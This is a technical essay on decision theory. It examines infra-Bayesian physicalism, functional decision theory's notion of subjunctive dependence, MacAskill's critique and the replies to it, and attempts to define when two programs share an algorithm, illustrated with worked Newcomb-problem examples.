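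A causal agent cannot use the same device, because the imaginary copy has no physical effects. If the agent took itself to be the copy, it would be indifferent between all its options. Oesterheld mentions that the notion of a cause could be widened so that the copy "logically causes" the choices of the physical agents. He believed that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, preferred such a theory.

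A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, replied that the original updateless decision theory already handled the bridge problem this way, and asked what the new version added. Oesterheld answered that others had abandoned evidential decision theory because of cases like the smoking lesion, which he did not think refuted it, whereas he had started from the bridge problem and reached a similar theory. He was still undecided about the proposal, and wondered whether an ordinary evidential agent should instead treat anything it might be as itself.

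### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* set out a more ambitious theory, a formal decision theory in which each of an agent's hypotheses covers both the outputs of computations and the state of the physical world. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms, such as particles or cells on a grid. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then extends each hypothesis to what Kosoy and Appel call "physically manifest facts about computations". Roughly, it determines which computations the universe executes. The agent is itself a computation, so it can use the result to locate itself.

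The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility an exact probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions without any view about which is right. It judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Economists call uncertainty without exact probabilities "Knightian", after Frank Knight.

A simplified version with two programs and no probabilities is enough to convey the idea. Programs A and B are about to receive the input of $200,000 and 0.7, and each will return "one box" or "both". A slip of paper inside the predictor has one of these two answers written on it. The example needs four symbols:

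- *y* is a pair of outputs, one for A and one for B, so it has four possible values.
- *φ* is the physical state, which in this case is just what the slip has on it.
- *H* is the hypothesis, a list of the combinations (*y*, *φ*) that the agent considers possible.
- *M*(*φ*) is the set of all pairs *y* that *H* allows in combination with *φ*.

A fact about the programs is manifest in *φ* if it holds for every pair in *M*(*φ*). If a program's output is the same in every pair, the universe must be running that program. This tests whether the same physical state would still have been possible if the program had returned something else. Chalmers's test instead varied the states of a physical system and kept the program fixed.

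Suppose the slip reads "one box". The table gives the result for four hypotheses (our illustration).

| Hypothesis | Pairs in *M*("one box") | Programs that must be running |
|---|---|---|
| The slip shows B's output | B returns "one box", A returns either | B |
| The slip shows B's output, and A and B always agree | both return "one box" | A and B |
| A coin toss settled what is on the slip | all four pairs | neither |
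| A coin toss settled what is on the slip, and both programs return "one box" | both return "one box" | A and B |

Under the first hypothesis, what is on the slip depends on B but not on A. The slip would have read "both" if B had returned "both", but it would have read "one box" whatever A returned. The second hypothesis adds the algebra that makes A and B equivalent. If A had returned "both", B would have too, so the slip depends on both programs. Under the third hypothesis, the slip depends on neither program.

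The last row shows how the method can go wrong. The hypothesis allows no other outputs, so both programs count as running even though the slip has nothing to do with either. The same thing happens with any mathematical fact that the agent takes as settled. For example, if it asks whether the universe is running the sum 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. The question is therefore meaningful only for programs whose results the agent has left open.

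The full transform supposes that a program had returned something different and checks whether the hypothesis still permits the outcome. If the hypothesis is a single probability distribution, it rules out the outcome of almost any such change, and nearly every program then counts as always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore need sets of distributions. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour, because without it the theory gives no meaningful account of what would follow from the choices the agent does not make. Proof-searching agents had a similar problem with spurious counterfactuals.

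### The four programs under the bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel's theory deals with computations in general, so we reached the verdicts on the box programs ourselves by applying the simplified version. Program B counts as running A if the hypothesis includes the fact that their outputs agree. If the agent has not yet done the algebra and treats the two outputs as unrelated, a predictor that contains B gives it no reason to think that A is running.

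For table C, let *φ* be the entry in the relevant row. If a programmer copied the table from A, the hypothesis allows only combinations in which the entry equals A's output, so A must be running in that world. This is correct, since the programmer ran A 16 times. But the test applies to the world as a whole, so it does not show whether the table itself runs A or only records earlier runs of A. An agent that wants to know which object it might be still has to decide that separately.

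If coin tosses filled the table, all combinations are possible and A need not be running anywhere. So the simplified test distinguishes a copied table from an accidental one, as the origin criterion does. But this distinction disappears if the agent learns that all 16 entries happen to match its outputs and crosses off the combinations in which they differ. *H* then contains the same combinations as it did for the copied table, and A counts as running, because *H* includes only which combinations are possible and not why they are. To keep excluding the accidental table, the agent has to treat the match as a fact it learned about this world, not as a limit on what A could have returned. The same choice arises for program D, which A knows agrees with it on 16 inputs for reasons unrelated to copying.

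The test also applies to the intermediate steps of a program, because each step is itself a small program. Let V be the step in which A calculates the value of taking both boxes. Given the input of $200,000 and 0.7, V returns 500,000. A machine that runs A holds this figure in its memory, so V must be running there. A machine that runs B holds the threshold 0.6 instead. If the hypothesis connects only the final answers of A and B, the contents of B's memory don't determine the output of V. A and B are then different under the test, as they are under a strict reading of the structure criterion.

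This difference also disappears if the agent knows enough arithmetic. V always equals 2,000,000 times the threshold minus 1,000,000 times the accuracy, which is 1,200,000 − 700,000 = 500,000 in this case (our arithmetic). An agent that adds this equation to its hypothesis can no longer change V's output without changing the threshold too. It must then count V as running on B's machine, although no part of that machine ever holds the figure 500,000. Each such fact can add to the programs that count as running, and an agent that knew all of mathematics would count every program as running everywhere. So the agent's verdict on B depends on which facts it has left open, as well as on what B does.

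### Dependence on the prior, and the monotonicity problem

If everything depends on the hypothesis, it matters how the agent chooses one. Suppose it prefers short descriptions, as is usual, and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. An arbitrary list of C's 16 entries takes 16 bits. The rival hypothesis, that somebody ran A and copied the results, has to describe both A and the copying. A's inequality takes 200 bits to type out, so if the hypothesis has to include all of it, the agent favours the arbitrary list by a factor of at least 2¹⁸⁴. If the agent's model of the world already contains A for other reasons, and the copying takes only 10 more bits to describe, the agent favours copying by 64 to 1 (our arithmetic).

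The same small table can therefore count as running A for an agent that already has A in its model of the world, but not for one that doesn't. The problem shrinks as tables grow, because the description of A and the copying gets hardly any longer. So a predictor with a large cache of A's past answers would give A strong reason to believe that the world runs A, whatever else was in A's model. What counts as a short description also depends on the prior, through the language in which the agent writes its hypotheses.

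Another objection concerns what such an agent can want. The bridge transform identifies which programs must be running, but not which programs aren't running. For example, when the slip comes from a coin toss, the universe doesn't have to run A but still could, and the transform leaves both possibilities open. "Neither" in the table of hypotheses means only that neither program has to be running.

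An agent that judges its options by the worst case will then have trouble if it dislikes some computation. In the worst case, that computation runs no matter what the agent does, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent it. The theory avoids this by imposing a monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never regard a world as worse because more computations run in it. Human preferences do not seem to follow this principle. Most people who think a detailed enough simulation of a person has experiences would much prefer that nobody ran a simulation of someone in agony.

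About a year after the theory appeared, a commenter on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, evidently Kosoy, wrote that the strongest objection to it was the conflict between this principle and human preferences. She had found no new problems with the theory since then, but had made little progress on its open problems. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim. The theory was still her best guess about naturalised induction.

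## What functional decision theory requires, and the charge that it is indeterminate

An agent that uses a bridge hypothesis is trying to find itself in a model of the world. An agent that follows functional decision theory has the slightly different task of working out what would change if its decision function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares, who set out the theory in 2017, say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. They take no position on whether functions exist apart from the systems that compute them, and speak of them as objects only for simplicity.

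When the agent considers an option, it imagines changes in everything that depends on its decision function's output and in nothing else. The theory's advice is therefore only as definite as the list of things that depend on that output, and critics say there is no definite list.

### The equation and the node that the agent changes

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend the action with the highest expected value. They disagree about how an agent should imagine taking an action that it may not take. Yudkowsky and Soares give the functional answer in this equation:

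FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(⌜FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)⌝ = *a*))

- *P* is the agent's set of probabilities, which cover mathematical facts, such as the sum of 6288 and 1048, as well as physical ones.
- *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables change when another changes, whether the link is causal or logical.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is its average.
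- "do" is an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one node and recalculates only what lies downstream, as timeless decision theory does.
- ⌜FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)⌝ is the node in the graph that stands for the result of this very calculation.

The corner marks (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining) turn the calculation into a name, so the agent can include the node in its graph without knowing its value, much as one can write "the millionth prime" without knowing which number that is. The agent's model then contains a node whose name refers to the model. This apparent circularity is allowed because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, shows that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

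A causal agent's equation is almost the same, except that "do" sets the agent's physical action. The functional agent also responds differently to observations. When it sees something new, it keeps *P* as it was and moves to another node, the one for its output given that observation. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as updateless decision theory does, but think that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.)

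In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the node to the agent's action and to the forecast. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, setting the node to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "both" makes it full with probability 0.01. The expected values are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

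An agent that can follow this reasoning will also expect itself to take one box, and so be 99% sure that the million is there. It still doesn't take both boxes, because to consider doing so it has to imagine its function returning "both", and in that imagined world the box is probably empty.

An evidential agent gets the same two figures. The theories recommend different actions in a blackmail case, in which termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that reads the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. The functional agent's graph has an arrow from its output to the sending of the letter, but none to the termites. If the chance of termites is 10%,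 an agent that pays when it gets the letter loses $100,900 on average and one that refuses loses $100,000 (our arithmetic), so the functional agent refuses.

These verdicts depend on the arrows, which Yudkowsky and Soares drew by hand. Pearl explained how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent method for the other kinds of dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

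### Calculators, a scribe and an appointment book

There is no general method for deciding what counts as running the same decision procedure, so the best guide is the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Their calculator examples support the function criterion, since the calculators "may differ in design" or even come from humans and aliens with no shared history.

Their definition of a fair problem supports the same conclusion. They call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does in it, and they defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor is indifferent to how or why an agent takes one box. Programs A and B would therefore do equally well in every fair problem.

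Yudkowsky and Soares's next example is harder to fit to their definition. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it shows. They say her writing subjunctively depends on the calculator's output, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. But the scribe may not be able to add. If she can't, she would have nothing to write when given a new sum with the calculator switched off. She would then meet the origin criterion but fail the function criterion, unless copying an answer counts as computing it. Program C is like her notebook, because it was copied from A's outputs.

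They contrast the scribe's case with a coincidence, in which the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink, so neither colour depends on the other. But this test replaces one machine with another, whereas a functional agent imagines its function giving a different output. The alien calculator would fail the same test, because it would have gone on adding correctly even if the scribe had bought a machine that multiplied when it should add. The pink calculators therefore show that some matches don't count, but the test that rules them out cannot serve as the general test.

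Predictors fit the definition even less closely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function but does not literally implement it. The representation might be a mental model, a simulation or notes on scratch paper, and it gives the agent, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind.

Levinstein and Soares require even less than a representation. In one of their problems, Death will be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a traveller will die if she is in the same city. They allow that Death may know nothing about how she thinks and only look up a name in an appointment book. If the traveller regards the book as reliable, they say, it lists Damascus because her decision procedure returns "stay", so its entry depends on that procedure. The book needs only one entry about her, which makes it a smaller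 lookup table than C.

They also describe a case where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor bases its forecast on eye colour alone. A blue-eyed agent that follows functional decision theory sees no link between its decision function and the forecast, so it takes both boxes.

| Example | Computes the same function? | Derives from its outputs? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators of different design | yes | not necessarily | dependent |
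| Human and alien calculators | yes | no | dependent |
| Scribe | no | yes | dependent |
| Death's appointment book | no | apparently | dependent |
| Two pink calculators | no | no | independent |
| Forecast from eye colour | no | no | independent |

Neither paper states it, but the verdicts fit the rule that a thing depends on the agent's function if it computes that function or if its output derives from something that does. The rule doesn't settle every case. If a table filled in by coin tosses happens to match A on all 16 inputs, it has the same function as A over those inputs, but the match is as accidental as the one between the two pink calculators.

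Only the vocabulary used to state the theory supports the structure criterion. Levinstein and Soares write that a twin runs a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and soon afterwards that functions can have many instances. A and B compute the same function by different algorithms, so whether B counts as running A's decision procedure can depend on which word is used. Only inputs and outputs matter in their formal statement, which favours "function". Yet they also say that the theory needs an account of similarity between different algorithms, which nobody has, to deal with predictors who run a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent.

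Such an account would have to judge approximation by similar answers or by similar steps. Program D gives A's answer on all 16 inputs by an unrelated method. A copy of A with the prize mistyped as 400,000 shares every step with A but disagrees with it on four inputs. It isn't obvious which is the better approximation.

### Why one input is not enough

The equation changes a single node, the agent's output on its current input. But giving the same output on that input is too weak a test of whether a system runs the agent's decision procedure. If A faces $200,000 and an accuracy of 0.9, a program that always prints "one box" gives the same output as A, and so does a coin lying heads up, if heads stands for one box. The two pink calculators would also count as running the same procedure, because they give the same answer to the one question "What colour are you?"

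If agreement on one input were enough to count as the "same function", an agent that imagined changing its decision would also have to imagine half the coins in the world turning over. Requiring agreement on more inputs quickly rules out most of these coincidences. A device with random outputs agrees with A on one input half the time, on ten inputs once in 1,024 times and on all 16 once in 65,536 times (our arithmetic). "Same function" must therefore mean agreement on many inputs if it is to exclude coincidences.

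Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how many inputs two systems must agree on, or which ones. If the domain is too large, it excludes the predictors that the theory is meant for. D stops matching A, for example, once the domain includes a clear box holding $450,000. A psychologist who has studied only how people behave with boxes may forecast those choices perfectly and have no idea what the same people would do in the Death in Damascus problem. In the equation, the inputs even include all of the agent's beliefs, and no human predictor could say what an agent would do under every possible set of beliefs. Such predictors have to qualify through their representation of the agent, but nobody has specified a domain for that either.

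Small differences between inputs also cause trouble. Suppose two copies of an agent face the twin prisoner's dilemma in rooms with different door numbers, and each notices its number. Their observations differ, so the equation gives them different nodes, and changing one node has no effect on the other unless the graph also links them. Levinstein and Soares avoid this problem by stipulating that the twins have the same state of knowledge. Real twins never have exactly the same knowledge, so the agent needs to know which differences between inputs it can ignore. Choosing a whole policy would help, since one policy could cover both rooms.

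### Supposing that a function gives a different output

If A's calculation returns "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. A functional agent that imagines any other output is therefore supposing something impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles, and have no agreed theory of them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

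Proponents of functional decision theory regard the difficulty of reasoning from a logically impossible supposition as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. The agent needs only a narrow class of such conditionals, about how a forecast would change if its own output did. But the comparison with mathematicians is less reassuring than it looks, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can treat both answers as open, while an agent in Newcomb's problem may be almost certain of its own output and still has to suppose the other one.

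In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if one sum came out differently, either the whole of mathematics would be different or every mathematical statement would be true, because anything follows from a contradiction. He reasons that, since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, the imagined world would contain no atoms or electrons, and therefore no boxes to choose between and nothing for the agent to value. LessWrong posts were still linking to his essay in the summer of 2026, including *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June) and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (8 July).

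Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the essay, agreed that the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it. He thought none could, because physics is mathematics, so an agent using causal decision theory that imagines a different physical event is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument. His better reply relied on small formal models, such as agents that search for proofs, which have a well-defined set of possible outputs to compare. These models show that the idea is coherent in some cases, but they don't supply the general theory.

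Another approach is to imagine a different agent rather than different mathematics. This supposes nothing impossible, because A's designer could have written a different program. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggested a rule of this kind, on which one should act as an agent would if its builder had followed causal decision theory and known which problem the agent would face. Someone who builds a one-boxing agent causes a simulator to predict that it will take one box, and so causes the opaque box to be full.

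The same idea underlies a rival definition of dependence, which counts only correlations that would survive a change in the agent's source code. This definition excludes a forecast based on the agent's eye colour, because new code would not change the agent's eyes, but includes a simulation of the agent, which would run the new code.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it decided by a different function. They objected that the predictor has forecast the old function, so the agent would have to imagine her forecasting as if the old function had behaved like the new one, which is again an impossible supposition. This objection works if the agent imagines switching functions after the forecast, but if it imagines switching before the predictor starts work, the forecast changes through ordinary causes.

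The two definitions give different results for agents that resemble each other without a common origin. Suppose a human-made program and an alien one have independently arrived at the same decision function and play the twin prisoner's dilemma. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, each counts the other as running its own decision procedure, so both cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each. By the source-code definition, neither counts the other, because different human code would have left the alien program unchanged. Both defect and receive $1,000 each. The source-code definition is close to the origin criterion. It avoids impossible suppositions, but it does not count the alien calculator as running the same computation as a human-made one.

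### Predictors that run nothing like the agent

In one of his cases, MacAskill takes the dependence for granted and objects to the theory's advice. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times has simulated the agent choosing between two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb if she forecast that the agent would go right. The agent sees the bomb and a note saying she forecast "right". Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, because an agent whose function returns "left" almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill replies that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one. Demski compares that reply to the reasoning of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and concludes that the bet was a mistake. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by the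 probabilities before or after the agent sees the bomb.

The rest of MacAskill's case concerns predictors whose forecasts may not depend on the agent's algorithm. He points out that most ways of forecasting a choice don't involve running anything like that algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor might ask only where a person is from. She might instead know how the person chose before, or have painted the clear box green because green is the person's favourite colour and will be hard to resist. A forecast only slightly better than chance is enough for a Newcomb problem. On the natural reading, an agent following functional decision theory treats all these correlations as merely statistical and takes both boxes. It would then take both in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the case for the theory.

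Several commenters accepted this consequence for the nationality case and denied that it was a fault. If the predictor always fills the box for Scots and never for the English, an English person who takes one box gets nothing. One of them added that an evidential agent who knows she is English may also take both boxes, since no English person who takes one box gets the million.

Demski was more sympathetic to the objection. He thought that functional decision theory probably does recommend both boxes more often than its supporters would like, and proposed treating such cases as requirements for a future account of dependence. He also suggested that dependence could be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they grew up with. A Scot from this group who imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine the whole 10% choosing differently too. The result depends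 on how the predictor uses the figures. If the chance that the predictor fills the box equals the share of Scots who take one box, a shift of ten percentage points is worth $100,000, far more than the $1,000 in the clear box. If the predictor fills it only when a majority take one box, a rise from 30% to 40% is worth nothing (our arithmetic).

The green box is a more promising case for the theory than MacAskill allows. The predictor knows only how the person's procedure responds to one input, but Levinstein and Soares accept an appointment book that records no more than that. If her forecast would have been different had green not influenced the procedure's choice, the forecast passes the scribe's test.

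A forecast based on past behaviour can also depend on an agent's decision function. Suppose a predictor has watched an agent play 100 times and forecasts one box if the agent took one box in more than half of those games. She has no model of the agent, but its earlier choices came from the same decision function and caused her forecast. If the agent can't tell one game from another, its function must give the same answer in all of them. Once the predictor has a record of those choices, the agent earns $1,000,000 a game if the function answers "one box" and $1,000 if it answers "both".

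If the agent remembers the earlier games, its function receives a different input in each game and can return different outputs. It can then take one box just often enough to keep the forecast favourable. If it takes one box in 51 of every 100 games, it averages $1,000,490 a game (our arithmetic). The source-code definition gives no clear answer about a single late game, because the answer depends on when the agent chooses its code. If the agent could have had different code from the start, the record would have been different. If it could change its code only now, the record is fixed and the change doesn't affect the forecast.

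MacAskill concludes that the theory is incomplete until somebody explains subjunctive dependence. Demski answers that causal decision theorists also take their graph as given. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers. That is a fair point about how an agent learns a graph, but the theories still differ in whether they can explain what the graph means. Causal decision theorists can say, at least roughly, what an arrow means because somebody can intervene on the cause and watch the effect, whereas nobody can intervene on a mathematical function.

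### How dependence could begin

MacAskill also argues that the theory draws a sharp line where no sharp difference exists. He imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also puts the million in the opaque box. A functional agent takes both boxes, since the process is only a common cause of the choice and the money. In a second version, the process works through another agent, who inspects it, sees that it will make the person take one box, and puts the million in. MacAskill expects a functional agent to take one box here, because somebody is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding a person to the causal chain should matter so much, especially since one could replace her with a series of people who understand less and less of what they are doing.

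The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't mention agents, so a defender can reject this reading. An inspector who reads the result of the process without computing the chooser's function only adds a step to the causal chain, and the advice is to take both boxes with or without her. MacAskill's other series is harder to dismiss. It gradually changes the process itself into a full model of the chooser, so at some step the process must begin to compute the chooser's function, and the advice switches.

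Demski replies that every theory of expected value has such switches. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. Another commenter describes a traveller who chooses the cheaper of two hotels and changes her mind when the other becomes slightly cheaper. In these examples, however, the options are almost equally good when the switch happens. In MacAskill's series, the difference in value between the options jumps at the switch. With a 99% predictor, leaving the $1,000 behind goes from losing $1,000 to gaining $979,000 in a single step (our arithmetic).

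Levinstein and Soares have the means for a better answer in a footnote. An agent may be unsure which graph is correct, in which case it works out the value of each action under every graph and averages the results by their probabilities. Let *r* be the agent's probability that the forecast depends on its function. Taking one box then gains

*r* × $979,000 − (1 − *r*) × $1,000

compared with taking both, which is above zero when *r* exceeds 1/980 (our arithmetic). As *r* rises through the series, the value rises smoothly, and the switch comes when the two options are equally good, as with the hotels. It also comes very early, so even a slight suspicion of dependence favours one box at these stakes.

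This answer works only if the agent is unsure whether each process in the series computes the function. MacAskill could give the agent a complete physical description of each process. If that description determines whether the process computes the function, *r* is 0 up to some step and 1 afterwards, and the jump returns. The jump is avoided only if dependence itself comes in degrees or the physical facts don't determine whether a process computes the function.

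### The calculator with reversed signs

MacAskill thinks the physical facts leave open which algorithm a system runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreign convention is the opposite of ours, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody chooses to read the display. If so, an agent facing a simulation of itself would be free to count it as running the same algorithm or not.

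Some defenders reply that the foreign calculator first computes the ordinary sum and then adds the sign, so both machines depend on addition. A sceptic can equally say that the ordinary calculator first computes the foreign answer and then removes the sign. The order doesn't matter for an agent's purposes, because the two displays vary together under either description.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay makes a similar point with a simulation that works in French. When the agent returns "two-box", its simulation returns "deux boîtes", and the agent can compare that pair of outputs with the pair in which each takes one box. How the predictor uses the output then determines what goes in the opaque box. Suppose the predictor's machine runs A with the labels swapped, so that it prints "both" whenever A returns "one box", and her assistant fills the opaque box whenever he reads "both". The million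 still goes in exactly when A's function returns "one box", and A can work this out without deciding what the printed word means.

Changing the labels can change which logical function a circuit computes, not just the sign of its output. In our example, a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for "yes", the circuit computes "and", because the output is "yes" only when both inputs are "yes". The same circuit computes "or" if high stands for "no", because the output is then "no" only when both inputs are "no". Suppose a wire from the circuit controls whether the million goes into the box. We can describe that connection under either labelling if we use the same labels throughout, so relabelling alone doesn't leave the agent free to choose its answer.

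MacAskill has a stronger argument, which starts from the claim, accepted by Chalmers, that a physical system runs many computations at once. He supposes that part of the United States economy happens to have a structure that matches the agent's algorithm. When the agent imagines its function returning a different output, it must also imagine a different economy, which could change the value of the imagined world for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

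Nobody has wired the economy to the boxes, so only the mapping connects it with the agent. Giving less weight to longer readings would rule out such a match for an agent with many possible inputs but, as with the rock, not for one as small as A.

Demski accepts that a satisfactory account must exclude the economy, and calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He offers two reasons for continuing without one. Bayesians already treat probabilities as subjective, and the agent could treat its suppositions about its own output the same way. He also thinks everyone needs facts about which computations are running, since whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on them.

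These reasons are hard to reconcile. If dependence is subjective, two agents with the same evidence can disagree about whether a predictor's forecast depends on them without either being mistaken. Few people would say the same about whether an animal is in pain. Someone who relies on the second reason needs an objective account of when a physical system runs a given computation. MacAskill says that such an account would be the best reply to his objection, if it also gave the answers that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

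## Defining and testing shared causal structure, 2009 to 2026

The structure criterion could supply the objective account that MacAskill asks for, but only if someone can specify how closely the workings of two systems must match. Logicians have asked the same question about algorithms, and neural network researchers have studied it experimentally.

### Whether two programs express the same algorithm

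The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" under which two programs in different languages could express the same algorithm, while other programs that compute the same function express different ones. He thought the problem was probably "pie-in-the-sky". Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme answers, that no two programs are the same and that all programs computing the same function are the same. The second amounts to the function criterion. Yanofsky looked for a definition between these extremes by listing changes to a program that leave its algorithm unchanged, and *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) continues this approach. He admitted that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision".

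Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008; journal version 2009) that no definition of the kind Shore wanted exists. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 18 and 30, the modern version divides 30 by 18 and keeps the remainder, 12. It then divides 18 by 12, keeps 6, and stops because 6 divides 12. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes three subtractions. Another version uses the distance to the nearest multiple, so it replaces 30 with 6, its distance from 36 (our arithmetic). Two of these versions can pass through entirely different intermediate states, yet mathematicians call them all the Euclidean algorithm. Someone who has to run them on a machine that cannot divide may reasonably consider them different algorithms.

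Whether two programs use the same algorithm also depends on why one is asking. Suppose program Q transforms a text and program P works on the result. One can run Q once and store its whole output, which is faster, or rerun Q each time P needs another character, which takes less memory. Someone short of time or memory would treat these as different algorithms, while others would consider them much the same algorithm.

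Even one person with one purpose may not have a consistent notion of when two programs are the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree containing 63 yes-or-no facts. One program checks six of them, with each answer determining which fact it checks next. Another checks all 63 and looks up the combined result in a table with 2⁶³ entries. A series of intermediate programs look up the first *k* facts in a table and follow the tree from there. Each program differs from the next only in a bookkeeping detail. Someone who counts every neighbouring pair as the same algorithm must therefore count the tree and the table as the same algorithm, or deny that sameness is transitive.

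A similar series connects program A with table C. In the first step, A stores its answer to one of the 16 inputs and looks it up whenever that input occurs. Each later step stores one more answer, and after 16 steps the program calculates nothing and is C. An agent that cares about only one input can find a sharp boundary where the program stops calculating the answer to that input. But the boundary is in a different place for each input, so "runs A's decision procedure" would describe a particular run, not the whole program.

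Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness will suit a particular purpose. An agent facing a predictor has at least two purposes, since it wants to know both what varies with its choice and which system it might be. Their argument gives no reason to expect one relation to serve both purposes.

### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction offers a more exact way to compare a system with a proposed algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a system if some mapping pairs their states so that changing a value in the system has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm. Chalmers's conditions for running a program are similar, and they also cover states that the system never enters by itself. Researchers can reach some of those states with an interchange intervention, which has four steps:

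1. Run the system on a base input.
2. Run it on a source input and record one internal value.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace that value with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with what the proposed algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The proportion of base and source pairs on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the box example, suppose the proposed algorithm is A's own, with *U* as the value of taking one box and *V* as the value of taking both. The base input has $900,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 0.7, so A compares 700,000 with 1,200,000 and takes both boxes. The source input has an accuracy of 0.99, which makes *U* 990,000. The table shows our calculations of what happens after replacing the closest thing to *U* in each program.

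| Program | Value replaced | Comparison after the replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | value of one box, 700,000 to 990,000 | 990,000 with 1,200,000 | both |
| B | stored accuracy, 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.99 with a threshold of 0.95 | one box |
| D | rank of the accuracy, 2 to 4 | 4 with the sum's rank of 4 | one box |
| C | no such value | none | none |

A still takes both boxes because it has already used the old accuracy to calculate *V*. In B and D, the accuracy affects the choice only through a single stored figure, so replacing that figure has the same effect as changing the input. C has no value of taking one box. At most, one could replace the part of its row number that records the accuracy. This would select the entry for $900,000 and 0.99, which is also "one box".

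The 16 inputs give 256 pairs of base and source inputs. With these replacements, B, D and C all agree with A on 216 of them, or 84% (our arithmetic). A system can score well with the wrong structure because many replacements would not change the output of either program. Only the 40 failures show that the stored accuracy does not have the causal role of *U*.

The result also depends on which algorithm one proposes. One alternative turns the sum in the clear box into a cutoff and then compares the accuracy with it. All four programs agree with this algorithm on all 256 pairs (our arithmetic). The cutoff depends only on the sum, so any record of the sum can stand for it, including A's stored sum, B's threshold, D's rank for the sum and the other part of C's row number. To exclude C, the proposed algorithm needs an intermediate value that combines both inputs, as *V* does.

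### Which mappings to allow

B's failure depends on the assumption that each value in the algorithm must have its own place in the program. Without that assumption, we can describe B's two stored numbers, the accuracy *p* and the threshold *T*, in a different way:

*U* = 1,000,000 × *p*

*V* = 2,000,000 × *T* − 1,000,000 × *p*

On the base input, *T* is 0.95, so *V* is 1,200,000, as it is in A. To raise *U* to 990,000 without changing *V*, we must set the accuracy to 0.99 and the threshold to 1.095. B then takes both boxes, as A does. Since *U* exceeds *V* exactly when *p* exceeds *T*, B now agrees with A on all 256 pairs (our arithmetic). Chalmers required a separate physical region for each component, so B still does not meet his definition.

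C fails even when its states can be redescribed. With the prize fixed, *U* has 4 values and *V* has 16, so interchange interventions can combine them in 64 ways, but C's row number has only 16 states. D fails for the same reason if its ranks must be whole numbers from 1 to 4 (our arithmetic). In this small example, then, a structure criterion that permits redescription includes the compiled variant and excludes both the table and the program with a different design.

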